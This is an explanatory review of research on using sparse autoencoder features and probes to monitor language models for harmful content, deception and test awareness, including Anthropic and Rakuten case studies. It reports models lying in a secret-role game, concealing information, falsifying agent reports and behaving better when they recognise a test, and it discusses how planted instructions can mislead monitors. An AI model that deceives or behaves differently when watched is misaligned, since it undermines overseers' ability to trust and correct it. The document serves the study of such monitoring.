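The factual questions came from SimpleQA, a public set of questions deliberately hard for this family of models. Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions the model got right every time or wrong every time. A probe might do worse on ordinary questions, which include ones the model gets right only some of the time.

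Sentiment was the only task where pooled SAE probes did worse than last-token linear probes. On that task, an SAE probe using only the last token did better than a pooled one, which confirms that pooling was the problem. Pooled SAE probes did better on the other three tasks, but the moderation test sets are small. With 149 positive and 373 negative passages, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of nearly 0.02. Comparing methods on the same passages removes some of that noise, but small differences are still weak evidence that one method is better.

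### Prompted probing

Tillman and Mossing's preferred method, prompted probing, doesn't use an SAE. The monitored model processes the conversation a second time, followed by a question, such as whether the passage contains violence, and an instruction to answer yes or no. A linear probe then scores the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer.

An ordinary last-token probe depends on whatever information the model stores at the end of the text. The question prompts the model to gather information about violence from the whole passage and put it where the probe can use it. Tillman and Mossing think that maximum pooling over SAE features does something similar more crudely, by collecting signals that are already present at individual tokens. In principle, prompted probing could also use knowledge that the model would not represent without the question.

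When a monitor checks for several concepts, putting each question after the passage takes less computation, because the model can process the passage once and reuse the result. If the question comes first, the model has to process the whole passage again for every concept. Suppose a monitor checks a 1,000-token conversation for ten concepts, and each question takes 40 tokens. The model processes about 10,400 tokens with the questions first and 1,400 with them last. Tillman and Mossing found that questions at the end worked almost as well, so they used those. That still adds 400 tokens in this example, whereas an ordinary probe adds none.

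Prompted probing did best when training examples were scarce, but SAE probes were about as good when examples were plentiful. Prompted probing also transferred better to unfamiliar data. The tests covered harassment and violence detectors under two shifts, from English to other languages and between single messages and longer conversations. For a given score on familiar data, prompted probes matched or beat last-token linear probes in all four cases, while SAE probes did worse than the linear probes in two. Combining prompted probing with SAE features brought no substantial improvement.

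A developer could skip the probe and use the model's own answer to the question. Tillman and Mossing scored this by how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no", and it was a good baseline that required no training data. All the probes could beat it with enough training examples. The difference was largest for detecting wrong answers to factual questions, where even an ordinary probe did much better than the model's yes-or-no answer. But they put little effort into wording their questions and didn't let the model reason before answering, so a better-designed text classifier might have closed some of the gap. Adding up to 32 worked examples to the prompt didn't help, and it tended to worsen results on harassment and violence.

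Asking the monitored model a question also creates a risk that ordinary probes avoid, because a model disposed to hide something could treat the question as a cue to do so. Tillman and Mossing raise this possibility but argue that their results on wrong answers show no sign of it yet. A more immediate concern is that the conversation may contain instructions meant to mislead the monitor. Such instructions did not mislead GAVEL's small network but often misled GPT-4. Prompted probing falls between the two, because a probe makes the final classification, but it uses activations from a model that can follow instructions. Tillman and Mossing didn't test whether misleading instructions affect their method.

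### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Kantamneni and colleagues | Tillman and Mossing |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 113, mostly general | 4, three of them about harmful or false text |
| Monitored model | Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3.1-8B | A version of ChatGPT-4o |
| Tokens used by SAE probes | Last token; all tokens in one follow-up | All tokens |
| Features per SAE probe | 16 or 128 | 1,000 |
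| Strongest raw-activation probe without a question | Attention probe | Last-token linear probe |

Pooling and the choice of tasks explain much of the disagreement. Of the 46 tasks, those on hate speech and emotional tweets are the most similar to OpenAI's moderation passages. On these, Kantamneni and colleagues also found that pooled SAE probes beat last-token linear probes, by 0.04 to 0.07. If they had tested only tasks like these and had not tried an attention probe, they would probably have reached the same conclusion as Tillman and Mossing.

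On the same three tasks, the attention probe matched or beat the pooled SAE probe. Tillman and Mossing cite this work and mention its attention probes, but they didn't test one. They tried two simpler ways of combining raw activations from all tokens, taking the maximum of each component and averaging, and both did worse than using the last token alone. Unlike an attention probe, neither method can learn which tokens matter, so their results don't show that a probe needs an SAE to benefit from using all tokens.

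An attention probe with one head needs less computation than a typical SAE probe, which weakens Tillman and Mossing's recommendation to use SAE probes when computation per conversation is limited. The attention probe needs two dot products per token, while an SAE probe with 1,000 features needs 1,000. A monitor for many concepts could share some of these, but someone also has to train the SAE first. The SAE probe might still need fewer labelled examples, since an attention probe has to learn how much weight to give each token as well as how to detect the concept. Neither study compares the two at different training set sizes.

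The limit of 128 features probably also held the SAE probes back, since on most of the 113 tasks they kept improving as Kantamneni and colleagues added features. An earlier study, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used every feature in the dictionary, pooled over tokens and converted to yes-or-no values. Its SAE probes did better overall than raw-activation probes, but the raw-activation probes used only a single token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that converting to yes-or-no values made their own pooled probes worse, but they didn't repeat the experiment with all features.

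Both studies rely on AUROC, so neither shows which detector would catch more harm at a false positive rate a company could accept. OpenAI's harassment test set is also too small to measure this at a 1% false positive rate, which would be about four of its 373 negative passages.

### Whether newer SAEs do better

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all trained on the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. The newest was the Matryoshka SAE, a form of which Google DeepMind later used in Gemma Scope 2. Better SAEs might still change the result, but on this evidence, switching to the Matryoshka design alone is unlikely to close the gap.

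Over the same period, SAEs had become clearly better at reconstructing activations with a given number of active features. Kantamneni and Engels conclude that reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness, and they would like SAEs to be trained directly for practical tasks or interpretability, even if reconstruction gets slightly worse. Fomin used only the last token, so his mixed results from 2026 don't show whether pooled features would beat an attention probe.

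A reader who commented on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's informal account, doubted that even an ideal SAE would do well in this kind of test. An SAE with no reconstruction error and a clear meaning for every feature would be extremely useful for working out how a model computes its answers, but it might still lose to a linear probe on a concept that someone has already named and collected examples of. This is close to Marks's objection to the DeepMind study, and it implies that a company choosing a monitor shouldn't expect better SAEs to change the outcome.

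Kantamneni and colleagues accept that a probe might gain only a mild advantage even from a model's true concepts. They suggest testing this on small models trained to play board games, where researchers know which features the model should have. If probes built on those features generalised no better than linear probes, improving SAEs would be a poor way to get better concept detectors.

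## Whether an SAE feature detects what its label says

The SAE probes in these comparisons all needed labelled examples. An SAE would save far more work if a developer could search a list of feature labels for "threats" and set up an alert for when the matching feature activates. This is easy to try because websites such as Neuronpedia publish labels for the features of open SAEs. However, the usual way of producing labels can hide most of the cases where a feature fails to detect the concept it is labelled with.

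### How a feature gets its label

Language models write most feature labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, followed a typical procedure. They gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that activated a feature most strongly and asked for a short description of what the texts had in common. To check the description, they gave it to a second copy of GPT-4o-mini along with 50 texts that activated the feature at various strengths and 50 random texts that didn't. The label's score was the share of these 100 texts for which the second copy correctly predicted whether the feature was active.

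This is a reasonable test for false alarms. If a feature labelled "threats" is also active on recipes, some recipes will probably be among the 50 active texts. GPT-4o-mini will wrongly predict that the feature is inactive on them, which will lower the score.

The test is poor at detecting misses. A miss can show up only in a text that contains a threat but doesn't activate the feature, and random texts seldom contain threats. Suppose a "payment" feature never responds to gift cards, and one text in 1,000 mentions them. There is about a 5% chance that at least one of the 50 random texts mentions gift cards, and one such text would lower the score by only one point out of 100.

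A high score is therefore evidence that the concept is usually present when the feature activates, but it provides very little evidence about how many cases the feature misses. To measure misses, a developer has to collect texts that contain the concept, which the label was supposed to make unnecessary.

### A test on 500 concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well labelled SAE features detect the concepts they are named after. It used Gemma Scope SAEs on two layers of each of two models, the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each test, it sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's lists of labels.

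The positive examples for each concept were answers to everyday instructions that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept. The negative examples were the Gemma model's answers to other instructions. Methods that needed training had 144 examples per concept. The test set of about 72 texts also contained harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. For example, a test for riverbanks might include a text about a bank account.

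| Detector | Uses labelled examples of the concept | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Yes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 |
| Language model asked to rate the text | No | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with examples | Yes | 0.917 |
| Classifier that counts words | Yes | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | No | 0.695 |

An AUROC of 0.695 means that, given one example with the concept and one without, the feature ranked them in the wrong order about three times in ten. When Wu and colleagues instead picked whichever feature best separated the training examples, the average AUROC rose to 0.917. The SAEs therefore usually had a fairly good feature for the concept, but often it was not the one with that label.

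The choice of concepts favours SAEs because every concept was already the label of a feature in the SAE under test, whereas a company that starts from its own policy may find no matching feature. But the choice also hurts SAEs, because if a feature had the wrong label, GPT-4o-mini wrote test texts for the wrong concept, and the feature did badly even if it detected something else very well. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the labels, which mostly came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini and which they say tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Better labels might raise the score, but a developer who chooses features by label depends on the existing labels.

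Two details of the set-up could also have affected how well the features performed. The SAEs for the 2B model came from its base version, not the chat version under test. This can't be the main problem, since the features did worse on the 9B model, where the SAEs matched the version under test. The paper is also inconsistent about how it pools over tokens, describing the maximum in one place and the mean in another. A mean would dilute a feature that is active on only a few words. However, features chosen with examples went through the same final test and did much better.

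The word-counting classifier's score suggests that the test was easy. Texts that GPT-4o-mini writes about a concept tend to share a vocabulary, so a detector can do well by spotting words. The small differences among the top five methods are therefore weak evidence of how they would compare on concepts such as manipulation, which can appear in any vocabulary. The low score for features chosen by label is more worrying because counting words was enough to do well.

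Using a feature that already has a label also may not save much compared with training a classifier. Wu and colleagues estimate that generating 144 training examples for a concept costs about 0.8 cents. Someone still has to check that the examples resemble real misuse, but the texts used to test a label need the same check.

The *AXBENCH* paper also describes a way to get a detector from a description alone, which is as convenient as choosing an SAE feature by its label but doesn't require an SAE. Wu and colleagues used generated examples to learn one direction for each of about 16,000 concepts, training each direction for both detection and steering. They then finetuned Gemma 2 2B to turn a concept's description into a direction. On concepts left out of this training, the directions had an AUROC of 0.945 at layer 20 of the 2B model and 0.965 at the same layer of the 9B model. SAE features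 chosen by label scored 0.755 and 0.631 on the same layers. The test concepts came from the same kind of list as the training concepts, so the method may do worse on a company's policy.

### When a narrow feature replaces a broad one

A feature can have an accurate label and still miss a whole class of cases. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a broad concept can be spread over several features.

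In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides a concept into parts, such as mathematics into algebra and geometry. In one Gemma Scope SAE, one feature responded to tokens beginning with lowercase "l" and another to those beginning with capital "L". Splitting does little harm if the developer finds both features and combines them with OR.

Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the broad feature seems to work and misses its concept only where a narrower feature is active. The DeepMind team suspected feature absorption in its own SAEs.

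A hypothetical example shows why training produces this. Suppose p is the direction for payments and g is the direction for whatever is specific to gift cards, where p and g are perpendicular and have length 1. A message about a bank transfer has the activation p, and a message about a gift card has the activation p + g, since a gift card is also a means of payment. We can compare two dictionaries under the loss described earlier, where λ is the weight on the sparsity penalty.

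- With the directions p and g, the gift-card message needs both features at strength 1, and the penalty is 2λ.
- With the directions p and (p + g)/√2, the message needs only the second feature, at strength √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ.

Both dictionaries reconstruct both messages exactly, and both incur a penalty of λ for the bank transfer. The second has the lower loss, but it requires the payment feature to be inactive on gift cards. The encoder can do this by giving the feature the weights p − g, which produce 1 for the bank transfer and 0 for the gift card.

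The texts that activate this feature most strongly are about invoices and bank transfers, so anyone who looked at them would reasonably label the feature "payment". A rule like GAVEL's that requires "payment" would then never fire on a scam that asks for gift cards. Adding "OR gift card" to the rule would fix this, but someone would first have to notice the gap. A linear probe trained on both kinds of message has no sparsity penalty, so it could use the weights p, which give 1 for both.

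Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a toy model with four concepts. The SAE learned all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when one concept occurred only alongside a broader one, the broader concept's feature became inactive whenever the narrower concept was present.

One study of real language models tested whether features detect the first letter of a word, because the right answer is known for every word. One feature in a Gemma Scope SAE seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81, where F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases caught. But it was inactive on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead.

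The researchers then checked whether the "short" feature carried the missing information. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the linear probe for "S" as the main feature's was, but the feature was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting it to zero strongly reduced the model's tendency to name the right letter. After they removed the part of its direction that matched the probe, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

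None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the linear probe's F1 score on this task. In SAEs with few active features per token, the letter features tended to be right when they fired but missed many words. In those with many active features, they tended to catch more words but fire wrongly more often. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and concluded that changing the size or sparsity isn't enough to remove it.

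The first letter of a word is a much simpler property than a threat, so these results don't show how often features for threats or payments have such gaps. But absorption arises when one concept is a special case of another, which is common among misuse concepts. For example, every bomb threat is a threat, and every request for a gift card is a request for payment.

The main proposed remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, in which a small part of the dictionary must also reconstruct activations on its own. Suppose this part contains only the payment feature from the example. On the gift-card message, the squared error of the partial reconstruction is 2 if the feature is inactive and 1 if it has strength 1. Activating the feature at that strength raises the total sparsity penalty by 0.59λ, so the reduction in error outweighs the added penalty unless λ is large. This is a good reason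 to expect less absorption, but an SAE with less absorption may still lack features for many of the model's concepts.

### Rare concepts

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from known directions. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs, each with exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, two numbers that a developer working with a real model would not know.

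In the first version, all 3,200 concepts were equally common. The TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, recovered 99.9% of the concepts. The other three designs, which included BatchTopK and Matryoshka, recovered almost none, although they accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activations. Only three of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in BatchTopK's dictionary. Since TopK succeeded, the others can't have failed because the data lacked the necessary information.

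The second version more realistically varied how often concepts could appear, from about one activation in 16 to about three in a million. All four designs accounted for about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the concepts and the other three between 7% and 9%. Almost all the recovered concepts were among the most common. Matryoshka recovered slightly more concepts of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones. It also had the lowest similarity to the true concepts on SynthSAEBench, a separate artificial test in which concepts are correlated.

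This is a serious problem for safety monitoring if real SAEs behave the same way, because dangerous requests are rare in ordinary text. The problem depends on how common a concept is in the SAE's training data, so a developer can partly compensate by adding text about the concept, as Anthropic did for biology, but only for concepts chosen in advance.

The test is limited because its concepts occur independently, whereas related concepts in real text tend to occur together, and because its space is far smaller than a real model's. TopK's success on it may not carry over to real models. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs performed much like versions of themselves with random parts, and Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's advantage came from the test's simplified set-up.

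### Features that change between training runs

If SAEs found the concepts a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed between training runs. For SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They saw the same problem in three language models and several SAE designs. TopK SAEs were less consistent than SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty, which is another reason to doubt that TopK's success on artificial data carries over to language models.

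A monitor's "extortion" feature may therefore have no counterpart after someone retrains the SAE. Any rule that used it would need a new feature and threshold. Keeping the old SAE avoids the problem only until the company updates the language model, which changes the activations.

Features that reappear across training runs seem to be more important. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the wording. A developer could therefore train two or more SAEs and use only the features that appear in all of them, although this multiplies the compute needed for training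 and might exclude features for rare kinds of misuse.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that groups of unstable features tend to cover the same small region of activation space in every run, but each SAE divides the region differently. An SAE probe can adapt to this by learning new weights for the features in that region, but a detector that relies on a single labelled feature can't.

### SAEs with random parts

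A feature's label can also get a high score when the SAE has learned little. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. In one version, they froze the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they let those directions move at most about 37 degrees from their random starting points. In a third, they froze the encoder's directions at random values and trained only its thresholds and the decoder.

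For the BatchTopK design, labels for the version with nearly random decoder directions had an average score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. The researchers also measured how accurately a probe could classify texts by topic, language, sentiment and so on, using only the one or five features that best separated the examples. These are the results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Share of variance explained | Accuracy with one feature | Accuracy with five features |
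|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Decoder kept near random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Encoder fixed at random directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of SAEs, and recommend that anyone who proposes a new design compare it with these random versions.

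The comparison is less damaging to SAE-based monitors than it first appears, because a monitor needs only the encoder to compute a feature's strength. Two of the three random versions had trained encoders, so it isn't surprising that their features detected things. The relevant version is the one with a random encoder, and its accuracy with one feature was 5 to 12 percentage points below that of a fully trained SAE, depending on the model, layer and design. The fully trained SAEs were also significantly better in 21 of the 30 single-feature comparisons tested.

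This result is a much stronger reason not to trust labels. About 30% of the features with random encoder directions still had label scores above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. In a dictionary of 73,728 features, about 22,000 would have a fairly convincing label. Someone searching those labels for "threats" could easily find a match, even though the SAE had learned nothing about which directions matter in the model.

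### Deception

Deception is one of the concepts for which a ready-made feature would be most useful, because examples of it are difficult to collect. A false answer is a lie only if the model represents a different answer as true, and researchers have to establish that for each example.

Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. The usual way of labelling features makes these easy to confuse. If a feature activates most strongly on stories of betrayal and articles about fraud, a language model will label it "deception", although it may respond only to deception as a topic. A detector built on this feature could flag a spy novel but miss a model's false report that its code passed every test, because that report is an ordinary sentence about code.

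In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game in which players have secret roles, and checked SAE features while models lied during the game.

The prompt made the language model the secret leader of one faction in a game, and the other players demanded to know which side it was on. The model would probably lose if it admitted its role, but it could win by lying. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

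During these lies, Gemma Scope features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most examples. Only the feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active, and it might have been active on honest answers too, since the game is about secret roles. On Llama 3.3 70B, turning more than 100 deception-related features up or down didn't stop the model from lying, although the same method did stop it from mentioning bananas.

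DeLeeuw and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and some models played as few as two games. A model playing a role in a game may also differ from one that deceives its actual user. But we would expect this failure if the labels describe a topic.

The same study had more success with unlabelled features. It gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading, and the overall pattern of SAE features differed visibly depending on whether the model made the trade or refused. The features that differed most concerned financial transactions, market regulation and code for executing trades, so they may show only that the model was placing a trade, not that it was lying about it.

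Labelled examples alone don't solve the problem. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, using either raw activations or SAE features from the same layer of Gemma 2 27B. They tested the probes on four other kinds of lie. For comparison, they trained probes on half of each test set and tested them on the other half, using activations recorded after asking the model whether its last response was deceptive. The table gives the AUROC of the logistic regression probes.

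| Kind of lie | Raw activations | SAE features | Raw, trained on the same kind | SAE, trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

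Moustafa and colleagues conclude that SAE features perform about as well as raw activations. But on three of the four tests, detectors trained on the general dataset scored at or below chance with either representation, so those results can't show which is better. The last two columns are more informative because those detectors were trained on examples of the kind of lie being tested. There, SAE features kept nearly all the information that a probe on raw activations could use.

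The scores below 0.5 on the last test mean that the probes tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that when a model denies dangerous knowledge under safety pressure, it represents the situation in nearly the opposite way to when it simply makes something up. If so, there may be no single "deception" direction for a feature or probe to capture, and a monitor would need separate detectors for different kinds of lie.

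Linear probes can do much better on a narrower target. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes for falsification by AI agents that use tools, and reported an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 57% of the agent runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught only 19%. False alarms also add up over a run. If errors are independent, the 2% threshold will flag about a third of harmless runs with 20 turns.

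The agents in this test were Gemini models, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the transcripts afterwards. So the probe detected signs of falsification that GLM represented while processing the text, not anything in Gemini's own activations. A text classifier given the same transcripts might therefore have found those signs too.

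## SAE features in use at Rakuten and in model audits

Companies use SAEs despite doubts about feature labels. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses an SAE probe to find personal data in messages to its AI agents. Anthropic and OpenAI have used individual features to investigate why a model behaves as it does. These cases are the strongest practical evidence for SAE features, but they involve different tasks. Rakuten's detector checks every message, while investigators look for concepts that nobody had thought to collect examples of.

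### Personal data in messages to Rakuten's agents

Rakuten wanted to filter personal data out of messages before its agents processed them further. The detector had to be cheap enough to run on every message, and missing an address was much worse than raising a false alarm. The developers also couldn't train it on real customers' data. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, written by staff of Goodfire and Rakuten in 2025, describes the detector and calls it the first known use of SAEs in a company's safeguards for a language model. Goodfire had a commercial interest in a good result, because it sells interpretability tools and uses its promotional page about the project to invite inquiries about its product Ember.

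The detector uses activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model than the one that answers the user. Llama processes the user's message in parallel with that model, in chunks of up to 128 tokens. An SAE with 32,768 features converts each token's activation at layer 12 into feature strengths. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then classifies the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number or an email address, or as none of these. Because it classifies each token separately, the detector needs no pooling rule.

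Language models wrote all the training examples. The researchers tested the detector on more synthetic text, on synthetic text adjusted to resemble Rakuten's traffic, and on real messages in English and Japanese. The SAE probe found more of the personal data than probes on raw activations, and it lost much less accuracy on the real messages. Attention probes came closer to the SAE probe but still generalised worse, even after the researchers tried many settings and several designs. However, Google DeepMind had found that linear probes generalised better than SAE probes when detecting harmful intent.

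DeBERTa, a small text classifier finetuned on the task, matched the SAE probe when a method had to mark exactly the right tokens and beat it when marking half of them was enough. Goodfire accepts that finetuning is sometimes the better choice. It argues that with probes, once the second model is running, a developer can add a detector for another concept at almost no extra cost and without affecting the existing detectors. Probes on raw activations have the same advantage.

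Goodfire estimates that its probe costs a tenth as much as prompting GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as prompting Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. Most of the savings come from using a small model, Llama. The SAE adds little to the cost of running it, since the SAE's encoder has about 134 million weights, less than 2% as many as Llama. But Rakuten has to run Llama on every message, which a probe on the main model's activations would avoid.

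When the researchers prompted Llama to find the personal data itself, its F1 score was 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE probe. Llama's activations therefore contained information that the model didn't use when prompted. However, only the probe was trained on labelled examples, which may explain part of the gap.

### Whether a linear probe would have done as well

Goodfire tried three classifiers on the activations: logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees, random forests and XGBoost. It kept the best one for each kind of input, which was a random forest for SAE features and XGBoost for raw activations. Logistic regression on raw activations is a linear probe, but the researchers don't report its score. They also don't say which data they used to choose the classifiers. If they used synthetic data, XGBoost may have scored best by fitting quirks of that data, and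 the linear probe might have done better on real messages.

Decision trees also put raw activations at a disadvantage. A tree checks one component at a time, so it needs many checks to approximate the weighted sum that a linear probe computes directly. In Anthropic's bioweapons experiment, trees worked better on features than on raw activations, and logistic regression outperformed trees on both.

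This may also explain why SAE probes generally performed better when Goodfire assigned the wrong category to between 1% and 50% of the personal data in the training set. Almost all of these tests used random forests. Kantamneni and colleagues had compared SAE probes with logistic regression on raw activations and found no average gain from SAE features when labels were wrong.

Goodfire was surprised by its results and suggests several explanations. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies, and classifying tokens differs from classifying whole prompts. Japanese may also have mattered, because Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support it. On familiar English-only data, probes on raw activations did better than SAE probes.

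The small dictionary may also have helped. It had eight features for each component of the activation, compared with 32 in most earlier work, and Goodfire expects larger dictionaries to split concepts into narrower features that generalise worse. There is little evidence for this. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size hardly mattered, and Goodfire's Japanese-only SAE, which used the larger ratio, still beat raw activations, although only on familiar data.

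In a podcast interview, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire discussed why SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations at detection, including detection of personal data. The Rakuten project shows that an SAE probe can work in a real product and generalise well from synthetic data. Finding out whether the SAE was necessary would require running logistic regression on the same raw activations and testing it on the same real messages.

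The results also don't include the share of harmless messages that the detector altered. Rakuten may be able to tolerate quite a high share, because a false alarm might only hide an order number, but a company that suspends accounts or calls in a human reviewer after each alarm could not.

### Awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing a model, companies test it in staged situations, such as one where an AI agent could delete evidence of its own misconduct. If the model recognises the test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's September 2025 report on its tests of that model, describes how the company used SAE features to investigate this possibility. Anthropic believes this was the first such examination of a leading model's internals before release.

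The researchers used a method called model diffing, which compares the same features in two versions of a model. They trained an SAE on one snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and checked that it also worked on others. They then ran the same texts through an early snapshot and the final model and computed, for each feature i,

Δᵢ = average strength in the final model − average strength in the early snapshot

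Finally, they inspected the ten features that had increased most on each set of texts. On one set of staged temptations, the top feature was one they labelled "fake or suspicious content". Features for fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also ranked in the top ten on some tests.

This method is attractive because it doesn't require examples of a model suspecting a test. People still had to interpret the top-ten lists, which also included features for word fragments and for colons in structured data that the researchers set aside. The model had also increasingly been writing in its answers that it thought it was being tested, so the SAE wasn't the only clue.

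The researchers then tested whether these features affected behaviour. In 100 staged scenarios, the unmodified model mentioned a test more than 80% of the time and never took the harmful action. The researchers then pushed its activations away from one suspected direction at a time. Every direction reduced how often the model mentioned a test, and some raised the rate of harmful actions, to at most 8% or 9%. Ten randomly chosen features, used at the same strength, reduced the mentions less and caused no harmful actions. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain part of the model's good behaviour on this set. On a different test, about financial crimes, the rate of harmful actions stayed at zero under every intervention.

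Some of the directions didn't come from the SAE. The researchers made one by taking the activations for a sentence that called the scenario fictional and subtracting those for a sentence that called it real. In longer automated audits, suppressing either this direction or the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. Once the researchers knew which concept to look for, a direction made from two short sentences worked about as well as the SAE feature.

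Anthropic also tried using the features to detect harmful answers. The researchers collected ten answers from an early snapshot of the model to each of the 100 prompts. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features were only slightly better than chance at telling harmful answers from harmless ones. They did even worse when the researchers used only the prompts. The "fake or suspicious content" feature had led to one of the audit's main findings, but it would have been poor at flagging harmful answers.

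Comparing the snapshots revealed no features for deception or secrecy. Anthropic doesn't treat this as proof that the model never deceives, because the relevant features might be missing from the SAE, have misleading labels or not have changed much during training.

### Concealment in Claude Opus 4.5

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 described a search for concealment by the model. In one automated audit, an early snapshot received fake search results saying that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team. The model told the user about recent progress in interpretability but didn't mention the news.

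The researchers checked which of their SAE's roughly 3 million features were active. Some responded to prompt injection (an attempt to manipulate a model through text planted in its input) and to ignoring such attempts. Another was labelled "holding back one's true thoughts". Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model recognised the results as fake and kept quiet because its training had taught it to ignore planted text, but internally represented its silence as concealment.

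To check this, Anthropic monitored the same features on a random subset of transcripts from later training and found the pattern again in a number of them. In one, the model had silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals. As a second check, the researchers had the model analyze the original conversation as if it were an outside commentator. In 12 of 30 attempts, the model wrote that the answer could count as uncooperative or deceptive.

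These checks make the interpretation more plausible but don't confirm it. A model may classify an omission as deceptive when it analyses a transcript, even if it didn't represent it that way when it made the omission. The card also doesn't report how often the "holding back" feature was active when the model hid nothing, which matters because many features are active on every token. Someone who already finds a transcript suspicious can often find a feature whose label fits the suspicion.

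Anthropic labelled a second feature "fraud/deception" because the texts that activated it most strongly described scams and false identities. But it was also often active when someone asked the model to play a human character, including in a harmless exercise for call-centre staff. In another conversation, it became active at an instruction to write empathetic, professional emails, before any mention of misleading the reader.

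Anthropic couldn't determine whether the model regarded the role-play as deceptive or was only checking whether it might be. The behaviour is an interesting lead for an auditor, and the company concluded that developers should explain to models when role-play is acceptable. But it would cause a monitor to raise false alarms on customer-service bots with human names.

The repeated suppression experiments also gave less clear results than before. On the automated audits, random features had a similar but weaker effect. On tests of deception and flattery, they sometimes changed the scores about as much as the features for test awareness did. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested influenced Opus 4.5 less than it had influenced Sonnet 4.5. The company had removed training material that it suspected of encouraging this awareness, but the final model still mentioned tests about as often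 as Sonnet 4.5.

SAEs have stayed in use since then. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features among its practical tools for investigating behaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion in that model. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the Mythos card, also describes an automated system that periodically sampled training transcripts and used features for concepts such as deception and distress. This is closer to monitoring, but a safeguard has to judge each conversation, not just the sample needed to notice a trend in training.

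### OpenAI's persona features

Finetuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, used model diffing to find what changes inside GPT-4o when this happens.

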